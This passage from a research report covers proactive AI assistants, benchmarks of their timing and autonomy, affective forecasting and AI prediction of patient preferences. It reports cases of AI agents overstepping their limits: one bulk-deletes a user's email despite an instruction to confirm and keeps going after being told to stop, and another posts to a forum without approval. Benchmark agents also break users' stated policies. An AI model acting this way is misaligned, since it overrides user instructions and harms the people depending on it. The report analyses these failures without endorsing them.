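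Better timing, however, accounted for less of the improvement than knowing which files and pages were relevant. When the researchers removed the trigger and asked for a suggestion at every event, F1 fell by only 3.2 points on average. When they kept the trigger but replaced the relevant files and pages with random ones, F1 fell by 8.6 points. The benchmark may exaggerate this difference. Its annotators rejected every possible suggestion at only about 14% of events, so an assistant that makes a suggestion at every event loses few points. People at work would probably be less tolerant of constant suggestions.

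The comparison also doesn't show how a frontier model would do as the trigger, since the largest language model in that role had 8 billion parameters. None of the triggers was well calibrated. On average, the graph model's stated probabilities were off by about 33 percentage points and the language models' by 59 to 66. The graph model can therefore rank moments fairly well but can't supply the accurate probabilities that an action threshold requires.

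### How often is the timing right?

Results are less encouraging on a benchmark made from real behaviour. Tang and colleagues recorded more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by university students, and divided it into 28,528 events, about a quarter of which involved an AI chatbot. They assumed that people needed help at the moments when they turned to a chatbot. They then gave AI models the five minutes of activity before each moment and asked them to tell these moments apart from similar ones when the person hadn't asked for anything.

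Roughly half the test cases were real requests, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The best model without extra training, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 64.4% of the time. Most of the others predicted a need for help far too often. Qwen3-VL-Plus caught 97% of the real requests but was right only 53% of the time overall, because it predicted a need for help in most of the other cases too.

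DeepSeek's result would look worse in daily use. It caught 81% of the real requests and raised a false alarm at about 52% of the other moments. If a quarter of moments are real requests, as in the students' records, only about a third of its offers would come at the right time. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic because the test deliberately used hard cases and left out periods when the user was idle. But even with half the false alarm rate, only about half of the offers would come at the right time.

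The models did worse at guessing what the person wanted. They had to choose the type of request, such as looking up information or writing code, and the best model was right 38% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step gave mixed results. It led them to overthink simple situations and imagine problems the user might have in the future.

Training on 741 real cases from the recordings raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on timing from 57.3% to 74.0%. Training on the same number of AI-written cases raised it to only 62.1%. One reason may be that people ask for help in bursts, with several questions close together and then a long gap, whereas a language model choosing the moments spread them much more evenly. Records of a user's habits over a longer period also helped, raising average accuracy from 53.7% to 60.1% when organised as a graph.

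The models in this test are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may do better. A bigger problem is that the benchmark defines a right answer by whether the student asked for help. A student who opens a chatbot wants help at that moment but might still have disliked an assistant that offered it first, and a student who never asked might have been glad of an offer. Proactive assistants exist partly to meet needs that people don't turn into requests.

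### PROACTIVITY-GYM

PROACTIVITY-GYM, which Oh and colleagues released in September 2026, is meant to test the whole process. It has 10 scenarios, each covering 7 to 10 simulated days in an area such as travel, shopping or health. Together they contain 124 tasks, some of which appear only if the agent acted correctly earlier.

In one scenario, Jordan asks on Monday whether a computer monitor really costs £150. A good assistant answers the question and works out that Jordan's laptop will need a £10 cable. On Tuesday, Jordan has 20 minutes free on the phone, which isn't enough time to both review the purchase and discuss the warranty. The purchase should come first because orders close at noon, while Jordan can add the warranty any time in the next 30 days. By Sunday, the price has dropped by £15. If Jordan has bought the monitor, the assistant should prepare a claim for the difference and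 ask before submitting it.

Each scenario has three versions of the user, who want the assistant to do different amounts on its own. One version of Jordan wants to approve the plan before the assistant saves it to a shared collection. Another lets the assistant save the plan but not buy anything. The third also lets it place the £160 order. All three want to approve any claim.

The researchers tested each of nine language models in up to three harnesses (the software that gives a model tools, memory and permissions). Each of the 23 combinations went through every scenario nine times, three times with each version of the user. The researchers scored how useful the work was, whether the agent handled an urgent task first and explicitly put off the other one, and how often it chose the depth the user wanted. The table shows five of the nine models, with scores averaged over their harnesses.

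| Model | Useful work (out of 100) | Urgent task first, other one deferred | Preferred depth matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 17.8% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 43.9 | 6.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 20.5 | 0.2% | 42.1% |

Claude Opus 5 had the best average on all three measures, but it matched the user's preferred depth on only about half the tasks. That share varied little between models. Opus 5 scored more than three times as high as the smallest Qwen model on useful work, but only 10 percentage points higher on depth. Similarly, extra reasoning effort raised GPT 5.6 Sol's score for useful work from 50.0 to 58.9 in one harness, while its depth score barely changed. Newer models, such as the GPT-6 Astra that powered dots at launch, may well do better work than any of these, but the results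 give little reason to expect that they will also judge depth much better.

Scores for deferring work are low partly because the marking is strict. Across all the combinations, agents picked the right urgent task 44% of the time but explicitly put off the other one only 11% of the time. An agent that reviewed Jordan's purchase and never mentioned the warranty got no credit, although it had its priorities right. The harness also made a large difference. Opus 5 scored 62% on this measure in OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal agents, and 41% in Claude Code. On depth, it did slightly better in Claude Code.

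The agents very often did less than the user wanted. When the user had delegated a task completely, they ended without a valid attempt to carry it out 77% of the time, and even Opus 5 did so 46% of the time. Some of these agents may have been too cautious, and others may not have noticed that there was anything to do. Overall, the agents matched users' preferences more often when users wanted to review everything than when they wanted to hand work over.

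Some of these failures involve breaking the user's instructions rather than misjudging what the user wanted. The agents had access to the user's stated policy and earlier approvals. An agent that saved the plan for the first version of Jordan would have correctly predicted that Jordan wanted the monitor, but it would still have broken an instruction.

### What people thought of it

Oh and colleagues also used AI models to judge how much a user would trust each agent. The ratings correlated strongly with the quality of the work (0.70) but weakly with whether the agent had respected the user's preferred depth (0.23).

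The 30 participants in the human study read 14 scenarios, including the one with the language student's unapproved review session. In logs of this kind, the assistant respected the user's preferred depth on day 2, ignored it on day 4, and respected it again on day 7. Its work was correct throughout. Average trust still fell from 4.43 out of 5 to 3.43, even though participants rated the appropriateness of the assistant's last decision at 4.71. One participant pointed out that nothing guaranteed the assistant wouldn't ignore the preference again.

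When two assistants did equally good work, participants chose the one that respected the user's preferred depth in 88% of comparisons. They did so about as often when they would personally have wanted something else, so they were judging the assistant by what the user asked for rather than by their own preferences.

Participants were also willing to give up some quality for an assistant that followed the user's instructions about asking, but mainly when the user required approval. In that case, 68% of choices went to an assistant that left out a detail but asked first, over one that did everything correctly without asking. When the user had delegated the task, only 15% went to the assistant that left something out but acted on its own as instructed. Most participants preferred complete work there, even with an unnecessary question. In terms of the action threshold, they seem to have counted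 acting without permission as a harm in itself. However, one participant stopped trusting an assistant that asked twice more after the user had told it not to.

Timing had the largest effect. Participants would accept correct help in only 27% of cases when it competed with what they were doing. They would accept help in 98% of cases if the assistant did the work while the user slept, even though the result would need correcting in the morning. This is partly because the daytime help in these scenarios used up computing power or an AI allowance that the user needed. But when daytime help took only ten minutes to review and threatened no deadline, 64% still preferred the overnight version. One participant who disagreed said they liked to be around to correct the AI if it started in the wrong direction.

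Working overnight avoids much of the conflict between asking and interrupting. If an assistant prepares something privately at night and shows it at breakfast, the user loses only the time it takes to reject a wrong guess. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the assistant has taken only actions it can restore. This works for the invoice, but not for a flight whose price goes up in an hour.

The exact figures deserve some caution. The simulated users follow fixed rules. A program decides whether to approve, refuse or postpone each request, and a language model only puts the decision into words. The simulated Jordan never approves something without reading it or changes their mind about the monitor on Wednesday, so the test can't detect approval fatigue or show how assistants handle wants that change. The researchers also decided in advance what each user needed, which a real assistant would be uncertain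 about.

The scoring adds more uncertainty. When two AI judges rated how complete and usable the same work was, one gave an average of 0.18 out of 1 and the other 0.35, but they ranked the combinations almost identically. The score of 65.1 is therefore better evidence that Opus 5 beat the other models than of how helpful a person would find it.

The human study has the usual weaknesses of written scenarios. Twenty-four of the 30 participants were students, and all were familiar with language models. They read several simulated weeks in under an hour. They also read in the log that the unapproved session caused no conflicts. A real user would have to check the calendar to learn that, and might find the session more annoying as a result. Or they might never notice the new entry.

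### Two failures from early 2026

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She wrote on X that she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she confirmed. This had worked on a small test inbox, but the agent began deleting messages in bulk from her real one. She used her phone to tell it to stop, which had no effect, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

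Yue's explanation was that the real inbox held more text than the model could take in at once. When this happens, the software replaces the older parts of the conversation with a summary, and the summary left out the instruction to confirm. The agent later wrote that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, which doesn't fit this explanation well. But language models often give unreliable accounts of their own behaviour, so the message is weak evidence against it.

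Either way, the main problem was that the agent broke Yue's instruction, not that it may have guessed wrong about which emails she wanted to keep. If it had shown her a list first, she could have corrected a wrong guess in a few seconds. A better predictor would have deleted fewer emails that mattered, but it would still have broken the instruction. This also isn't a case of an assistant overriding someone for the sake of what they will want later, because nothing suggests that the agent weighed her instruction against a prediction about her future wishes.

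The Information reported the second failure in March 2026. A Meta employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The employee followed the agent's bad advice, and for about two hours a large amount of company and user data was open to staff who had no permission to see it.

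Here the agent does seem to have misjudged what the engineer wanted. The engineer asked for an analysis and the agent published one, so it chose *execute* where the request called for *suggest*. If its setup required approval for posts, it also ignored an instruction. But the agent's technical mistake caused most of the damage, and an employee contributed by acting on the advice without checking it. The data would have been just as exposed even if the engineer had asked the agent to post its answer directly to the forum.

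The two cases call for different remedies. An instruction to confirm before deleting is safer as a permission that the software enforces, because an instruction in the conversation can be lost when the conversation is summarized. Duet's approval requests and the permission ledger in *Proactive Service Agents* both work this way, and either would probably have saved Yue's email. Requiring approval for forum posts would have shown the engineer the bad advice before it was posted, but that would have helped only if the engineer had read it carefully enough to see what was wrong.

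## How well do people foresee their own later wants?

People are fairly good at predicting which days will be better than others, but much worse at predicting how long a disappointment will upset them. If they could foresee their later wants perfectly, an assistant could still remind the designer about the invoice, but it would have little reason to second-guess a calm decision to resign.

Most of the research measures feelings rather than wants. The two can differ, since someone may want to finish a marathon without expecting to enjoy it. But people often choose by predicting how each option will make them feel, which psychologists call affective forecasting, and a bad forecast can lead to a choice they later regret.

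### How long feelings last

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked 194 students who had never been through a break-up to predict how happy they would be two months after one, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average forecast was 3.89. But 36 students who had broken up with someone in the previous two months rated their happiness at 5.42, about the same as the students who had never had a break-up (5.27).

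The students' forecasts about good news were much more accurate. Single students expected to be at 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students in new relationships reported 5.91.

People predicting how they would feel after a breakup may have imagined being left, while some of those who had been through one had ended the relationship themselves. The researchers therefore studied an event that almost nobody chooses: being denied tenure, a permanent university post. Assistant professors at the University of Texas predicted that their happiness would average 3.42 over the first five years after a denial. Former colleagues denied tenure within the past five years reported an average of 4.71, though there were only seven of them, so that figure is uncertain. The assistant professors did expect to recover eventually. They predicted 4.97 for years six to ten, close to the 5.23 reported by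 13 people denied tenure more than five years earlier.

Gilbert and colleagues' main explanation is that people rationalise bad events without noticing. Someone whose partner leaves may decide that the two of them were never well suited, but can't predict this, partly because the rationalisation works only if they don't recognise it. Another cause, known as focalism, is that people imagine the event and forget everything else that will be going on. Someone imagining life after a rejection might leave out a new job, the children's school play and the weather.

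### Did the question cause the error?

In most of these studies, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" afterwards. Later they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected that people misunderstood the first question and predicted how they would feel when thinking about the event.

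They tested this on 394 students before the 2008 US presidential election. John McCain's supporters predicted that their happiness would be about 3 out of 9 if Barack Obama won, whether they were asked about his victory or about life in general. After the election, those asked about life in general were much happier than predicted, while those asked about Obama's victory were about as unhappy as predicted. Across both candidates' supporters, the correlation between forecast and experience was 0.89 when the later question mentioned the election and 0.30 when it didn't. In a follow-up study, 75% of students who answered the general question said they had taken it to mean how they would feel when they thought about the result.

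In another experiment, students predicted their general happiness after an exam. To make the question clearer, researchers first asked some of them how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students who then got a worse grade than they expected, those asked only the usual question had predicted 4.42 and felt 6.36, while those asked the extra questions had predicted 5.40 and felt 6.03. The extra questions reduced the gap from 1.94 points to 0.63, so misunderstanding the question seems to explain much of the error but not all of it.

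Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies. People had overestimated their reactions by 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect, when researchers asked after a delay how they felt in general. The average error was close to zero when researchers asked right away how they felt about the event itself.

In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert objected that this analysis left out contradictory studies, misclassified others, and included experimental conditions designed to reduce the bias. By their calculations, people also overestimated their immediate feelings about the event, by 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine, Lench and colleagues disputed Wilson and Gilbert's recoding of the studies and pointed out that the error was still largest for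 general feelings after a delay.

They also ran a new experiment to show how much a short delay matters. People who had read a summary of an article about a child's death rated how bad they expected to feel after reading the full article at 4.92 out of 9. Others who read the full article reported 4.33 immediately afterwards, but only 2.93 after watching a neutral two-minute video.

Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood later. They disagree about whether people also overestimate their feelings about the event itself, and each average for questions about those feelings is based on only about seven studies. The employee who wants to resign at midnight may be right that they will be angry whenever they think of the manager, but wrong that staying would ruin the whole year.

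### Tomorrow and next week

An assistant will deal with everyday events, such as dinners and meetings, far more often than major ones, such as tenure decisions. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) had 209 people predict each evening for a week how they would feel the next day, and report their actual feelings up to nine times a day. On a 100-point scale, participants overestimated their positive feelings by about 3 points and their negative feelings by about 6. The error for negative feelings disappeared when participants instead rated the whole day in the evening.

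People could also tell which days would be better, although they exaggerated the difference. When someone predicted positive feelings 10 points above their usual level, the next day was only about 2.6 points above it. Forecasts for a whole week were worse. People overestimated their negative feelings by 16 points compared with their reports during the week, and by 8 points compared with their rating at the end.

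In a second study, each morning 69 people named the thing they were least looking forward to and predicted how it would make them feel. In about a quarter of the evening reports, they said it had not gone at all as they expected. Even so, they overestimated their negative feelings by only 0.16 points on a five-point scale, though the errors were larger for boredom and anxiety. If a user says they will hate Tuesday's dinner, an assistant should probably believe them, though they may feel slightly less bad than they predict.

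### Shopping while hungry

People also seem to assume that they will go on wanting what they want now. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) defines this projection bias as exaggerating how closely future tastes will resemble current ones. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (2003) modelled it as a weighted average:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

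If α is 0, the person predicts perfectly, and if α is 1, they assume that their wants will not change. Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 8 to someone when they are hungry and 2 when they are full. With α at 0.5, a hungry person predicts that it will be worth 5 to them after lunch.

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) found this pattern among office workers in Amsterdam, who chose a snack to receive a week later. Some made their choice at a time of day when they were likely to be hungry and others just after lunch, and the snack was due at one of the same two times. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over fruit.

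| | Delivery when hungry | Delivery when full |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose when full | 56% | 26% |

If the workers had predicted perfectly, the two rows would be the same. They allowed for their future hunger, which changed their choices by 33 percentage points on average. But their hunger at the time of choosing also changed their choices, by 19 points, even though it had nothing to do with next week's snack.

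Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang (2007) looked for the same mistake in catalogue orders for coats, gloves and other cold-weather goods. Customers were about 4% more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F (about 17°C) lower on the day they ordered it. The effect is small, but these customers were spending their own money and knew that the weather changes.

### Living with a disability

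Healthy people's predictions about illness and disability matter more, because some people use them to decide in advance which treatments to refuse. Philip Brickman and colleagues (1978) interviewed 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the paralysed people rated their happiness at 2.96 on average, which was above the midpoint but below the control group's 3.82.

Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) asked dialysis patients and healthy people to report their moods repeatedly over a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although the healthy people predicted that life on dialysis would be much worse.

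People may not adapt completely to disability, however. Using German and British surveys that had followed people since before they became disabled, Richard Lucas (2007) found that their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. Part of the difference from the earlier results may come from what the researchers measured. A patient can be in a good mood most of the time and still think their life is worse than it was. So a healthy person who says "I could never live like that" may underestimate how good their mood would be but correctly predict that they would be less satisfied with their life.

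### Ten years ahead

Over longer periods, the person making the prediction may change. Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much these would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion because people seemed to think they had just become who they would always be. In one test, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform today.

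The comparison relies on people's memories of what they used to be like, which may exaggerate how much they have changed. It also asks people to fill in a questionnaire as their future selves. Someone who is sure they will change, but doesn't know how, may reasonably give the same answers as today, and the researchers would then record a prediction of no change.

Some predictions of stability may be correct. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but didn't expect to become more so over the next ten. A meta-analysis of measured personality found a similar pattern for openness, which rises until adolescence and then levels off until old age.

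More recent evidence suggests that people do underestimate change in personality. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants rated the five main personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else on the list. Surveys that followed 166,971 people in four countries showed that these traits change about as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often more. But the participants were judging the average person, so they could still be right about themselves.

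The user who leaves a well-paid job for charity work is confident that they will always feel the same way. This research is a reason to doubt that confidence, but it isn't evidence that they will come to care more about money, since they could equally become more committed to the charity.

### Plans that reverse

Economists often model present bias with a simpler rule than the hyperbolic formula behind the gambler's change of plan. The person counts today's costs and rewards in full and multiplies everything later by the same fraction, β:

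value = today's payoff + β × (sum of later payoffs)

The full model also discounts each additional day, which makes no difference to the result here.

Suppose β is ½, and a task brings 10 units of discomfort on the day it's done and 15 units of benefit the day after. On Monday, the person considers doing it on Wednesday. The discomfort and the benefit are both in the future, so both are halved, and the plan is worth ½ × (−10 + 15), or +2.5. On Wednesday, the discomfort is immediate and only the benefit is halved. Doing the task is now worth −10 + ½ × 15, or −2.5, so the person doesn't do it, even though neither their tastes nor the task has changed.

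On Wednesday, doing the task on Thursday looks worth +2.5 again. A person who doesn't foresee the next reversal may put the task off every day, each time sincerely intending to do it the next day. A person who does foresee it might arrange a penalty for failing. If the penalty is due the next day, it has to be more than 5, because they will count only half of it. This is the idea behind commitment contracts, in which people stake money on keeping to a plan.

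The plan in this example reverses only if β is below two-thirds. Ned Augenblick and Rabin (2019) paid students to do tedious transcription tasks and estimated β at about 0.83. At that value, the task in the example would still be worth +2.45 on the day, so halving the value of future payoffs exaggerates the bias they measured. However, when the students predicted how much work they would choose to do later, they allowed for almost none of this bias. For an assistant, a small bias that people don't expect may matter more than a large one they have already planned around.

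### Different answers to the same question

Present bias reverses preferences in a predictable direction, but other changes are harder to explain. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions, about two days apart on average, with 60 comparisons in each. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

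On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. If someone departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time, two of their answers will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and even a model that always predicted their usual answer would be wrong 20% of the time.

People changed their answers more often when the choice was difficult, for example when one patient had waited longer but the other had more children. Those who considered more of the patients' features were also less consistent, and those who took longer to decide were slightly less consistent. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that an inconsistent user hasn't thought about the question.

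The participants whose answers were most stable tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or working out what they thought was important. Their earlier answers are probably a better guide to what they want if they were tired, and their later ones if they were learning. Keswani and colleagues conclude that one can't tell which it was from the choices alone.

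These were hypothetical decisions by people with no medical role, over two weeks at most. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the sample included only those who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions. The others may well have been less consistent.

### Which changes could an outsider correct?

Suppose a user asks an assistant in January to book three gym sessions a week, but by February is cancelling most of them on the day. They may have misjudged the gym, which turned out duller than they expected. They may be inconsistent, either because each session looks worse when it is about to start or because whether they want to go varies from day to day for no particular reason. Or they may have changed their mind and stopped caring about fitness.

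The assistant can learn about a user's reluctance to go to the gym by asking whether they still want next month's sessions. A user with present bias probably will, while one who finds the gym dull or has stopped caring will not. If the user says yes on Monday and no on Tuesday, the answers may be mostly noise.

An outsider has the best chance of correcting an error in someone's forecast, ideally before the person acts on it. When a user orders a parka during a cold snap, being cold may sway their choice, but it doesn't affect the assistant, which can mention that they returned the last two coats they bought in January. If they order the parka anyway, they do so with the same information the assistant has. A forecast about a divorce or a disability is harder to correct this way, because the evidence comes from other people and the user may reasonably think their own situation is different.

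Inconsistency is harder to correct because neither answer has to be wrong. If a user's answers vary at random, the assistant can ask more than once and use the most common one, provided the decision can wait. If the user has present bias, the assistant can point out the pattern and help them keep to the plan. But as with the gambler, the model has no rule for which day's valuation should count.

When a user has really changed their mind, there is nothing to correct. An assistant that keeps booking the gym for someone who no longer cares about fitness is acting on out-of-date information. But a user who still cares about fitness and finds the gym dull would cancel the same sessions, and might be glad of a tennis court instead. The assistant can't tell the two apart from the cancellations alone, so it has to ask why.

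## How well can other people or AI models predict what someone will want?

Close relatives predict a patient's medical choices correctly about two-thirds of the time, and AI models do about as well or slightly better. Guessing what most people would choose can be just as accurate as asking relatives. Nearly all of this evidence tests predictions of what people say they want now rather than what they will want later.

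### Relatives deciding for patients

When a patient can't make a decision, perhaps because of a coma or advanced dementia, doctors usually ask a surrogate, most often a close relative, to decide. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict which treatments patients would want. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in hypothetical situations, and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and is unlikely to wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart their heart if it stops.

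Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates correctly predicted what the patient wanted 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy either.

Later reviews found similar accuracy but disagreed more about the effect of discussion. *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making* (Spalding, 2021) reviewed 25 studies and judged agreement to be poor, though their quality varied. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found a median accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

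Among the studies that Clayton and colleagues list, Sulmasy and colleagues (1998) found that the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had talked about end-of-life care in detail. But in a much larger study of 2,750 pairs (Moorman, 2008), surrogates who had talked about it were less likely to say they didn't know, but no less likely to be wrong. Some mistakes may come from misunderstanding the illness rather than the patient. In a study of just 14 pairs, Volandes and colleagues (2009) showed some surrogates a video of a person with advanced dementia. All of them predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description.

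Even the 68% figure may overstate how well surrogates know what patients want, because most patients give the same answer to many of these questions. A study of emergency stroke treatment, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug had a surrogate who predicted this.

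Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the stroke example, patients and surrogates each said "yes" 97.5% of the time, so they would have agreed about 95.1% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. Kappa was −0.02 for whether the patient would join one kind of clinical trial.

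The surrogates tended to miss unusual wishes. When the alternative to the drug was a procedure to remove the clot, 19 patients wanted the procedure, and surrogates identified only two of them. A personal prediction would be most valuable for these patients, since a doctor who followed the usual practice would already give the others what they wanted.

Surrogates may also not be trying to predict what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (Hammami et al., 2019) cites a study in which 78% of surrogates said they focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

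### Predicting from what most people want

If relatives predict a patient's wishes little better than a guess at the most popular answer, a formula might replace them. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested one in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). Their rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. It used only the patient's prognosis. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than the 68% overall accuracy for surrogates, probably because the scenarios with enough data for the comparison were easier to predict.

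Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a formal proposal for a patient preference predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a particular patient would want.

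In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) built the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning. They trained three models on a survey of 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want CPR if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information a hospital would probably have on record, and the third added more about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, but even the highest accuracy, 70.6%, would leave nearly three in ten people with a wrong prediction.

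### A model of one patient

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a general language model for each patient. This means training it further on a smaller set of texts, such as the patient's emails, health records, past treatment decisions and answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses. Doctors could then ask the model what the patient would want, how strongly, and how much say the family should have.

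Earp's group has not yet finished and tested a prototype, but other researchers have tested language models on a simpler version of the task. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a patient's answers to 28 questions, each a choice between two cancer treatments that differed in cost, side effects and expected survival. The model then predicted the patient's answers to 20 new questions and got 70.5% right. When the researchers varied how many answers the model was given, its accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

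*CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, a conference study by the same group, had GPT-4 predict patients' choices between donor kidneys, such as one with a shorter wait and one that would work well for longer. GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice by the patient and 80.0% after seeing five.

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better. A bigger limitation is that the patients were synthetic. The kidney study used a statistical model of real patients' choices to generate 605 artificial patients, each with their own fixed weights for waiting time and kidney function. Real patients may care about something this model leaves out, or see the question differently on another day.

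### Is a correct guess enough?

Some philosophers object that even an accurate prediction is not the patient's own decision. In a strict version of this view, which Earp and colleagues trace to Stephen John, others should decide for a patient using only the reasons and evidence the patient would have used. For example, if most women of a patient's age would refuse tube feeding, a model might predict that she would too. That prediction may be right without including any reason she would recognise.

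Nathaniel Sharadin adds that group statistics may be the wrong kind of evidence about an individual. He compares the predictor to a court that holds a bus company liable for an accident only because it owns 99% of the blue buses in town. Predictions from group data can also be repeatedly wrong about the same people. In one of the surveys behind the 2007 rule, 75% of Americans said they would not want to be kept alive in a permanent coma. The rule predicts refusal for everyone, including members of religious groups who would want treatment.

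The usual reply is that the alternatives are worse, because surrogates are often wrong too and some patients have no surrogate. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues also argue that people can respect a wish without understanding it. If a patient would refuse treatment when in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, it helps to know that, even if nobody knows why.

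This reply is much weaker when the user is awake. The designer can say whether to send the invoice, so the assistant doesn't need to substitute its prediction for their decision.

Training a model on the patient's own words is meant to answer the objection to using group data. The model could even supply a reason for its prediction, such as an email in which the patient said they would never want to live as a friend's father did after his stroke. But *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that if such an email exists, the family can read it themselves, with more context than a model would preserve. Without anything like it, the paper argues, the model will fall back on what people in general want and present this as the patient's own view.

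Finding one relevant email among 40,000 takes more work than the first half of the dilemma implies, although a search tool could do it without predicting anything. The second half depends on whether a person's views on some subjects help predict their views on others. A study of about 1,000 Americans provides evidence on this.

### Simulating a thousand people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their life stories and their opinions on social issues, for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, including 150 questions from the General Social Survey on subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers then gave a language model different amounts of information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would.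 They have since updated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

The researchers withheld the answer to each question they tested and removed questions that overlapped with the interview. The table shows how often each method picked the answer the person had given.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic details | 60.4% |
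| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with both | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing someone's age, sex, race and politics improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over giving everyone the most common answer. The interview improved it by about ten, although it didn't contain the answers. This counts against the second half of Marchegiani's dilemma, at least for opinions, because a model can learn something about a person's view on one subject from what they say about others.

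Participants also played five games for real money, in which they had to decide, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The richer information didn't improve predictions of how they behaved in these games. The models also predicted too often that people would choose whatever earned them the most money. An assistant with this fault might bill the client for a job that the designer did as a favour.

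Models can also predict groups well while knowing little about the individuals in them. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measured how many survey answers would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one. On new questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of answers would have to change, compared with 5.6% for a method that just used the national result. An error this small is useful to a pollster, but it doesn't measure how well a model can predict whether a particular user wants to resign.

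### Why compare people with themselves?

The last row of the table matters because people don't always give the same answer twice. If someone answers a question differently two weeks later, a model whose prediction didn't match their first answer may not have been wrong about them.

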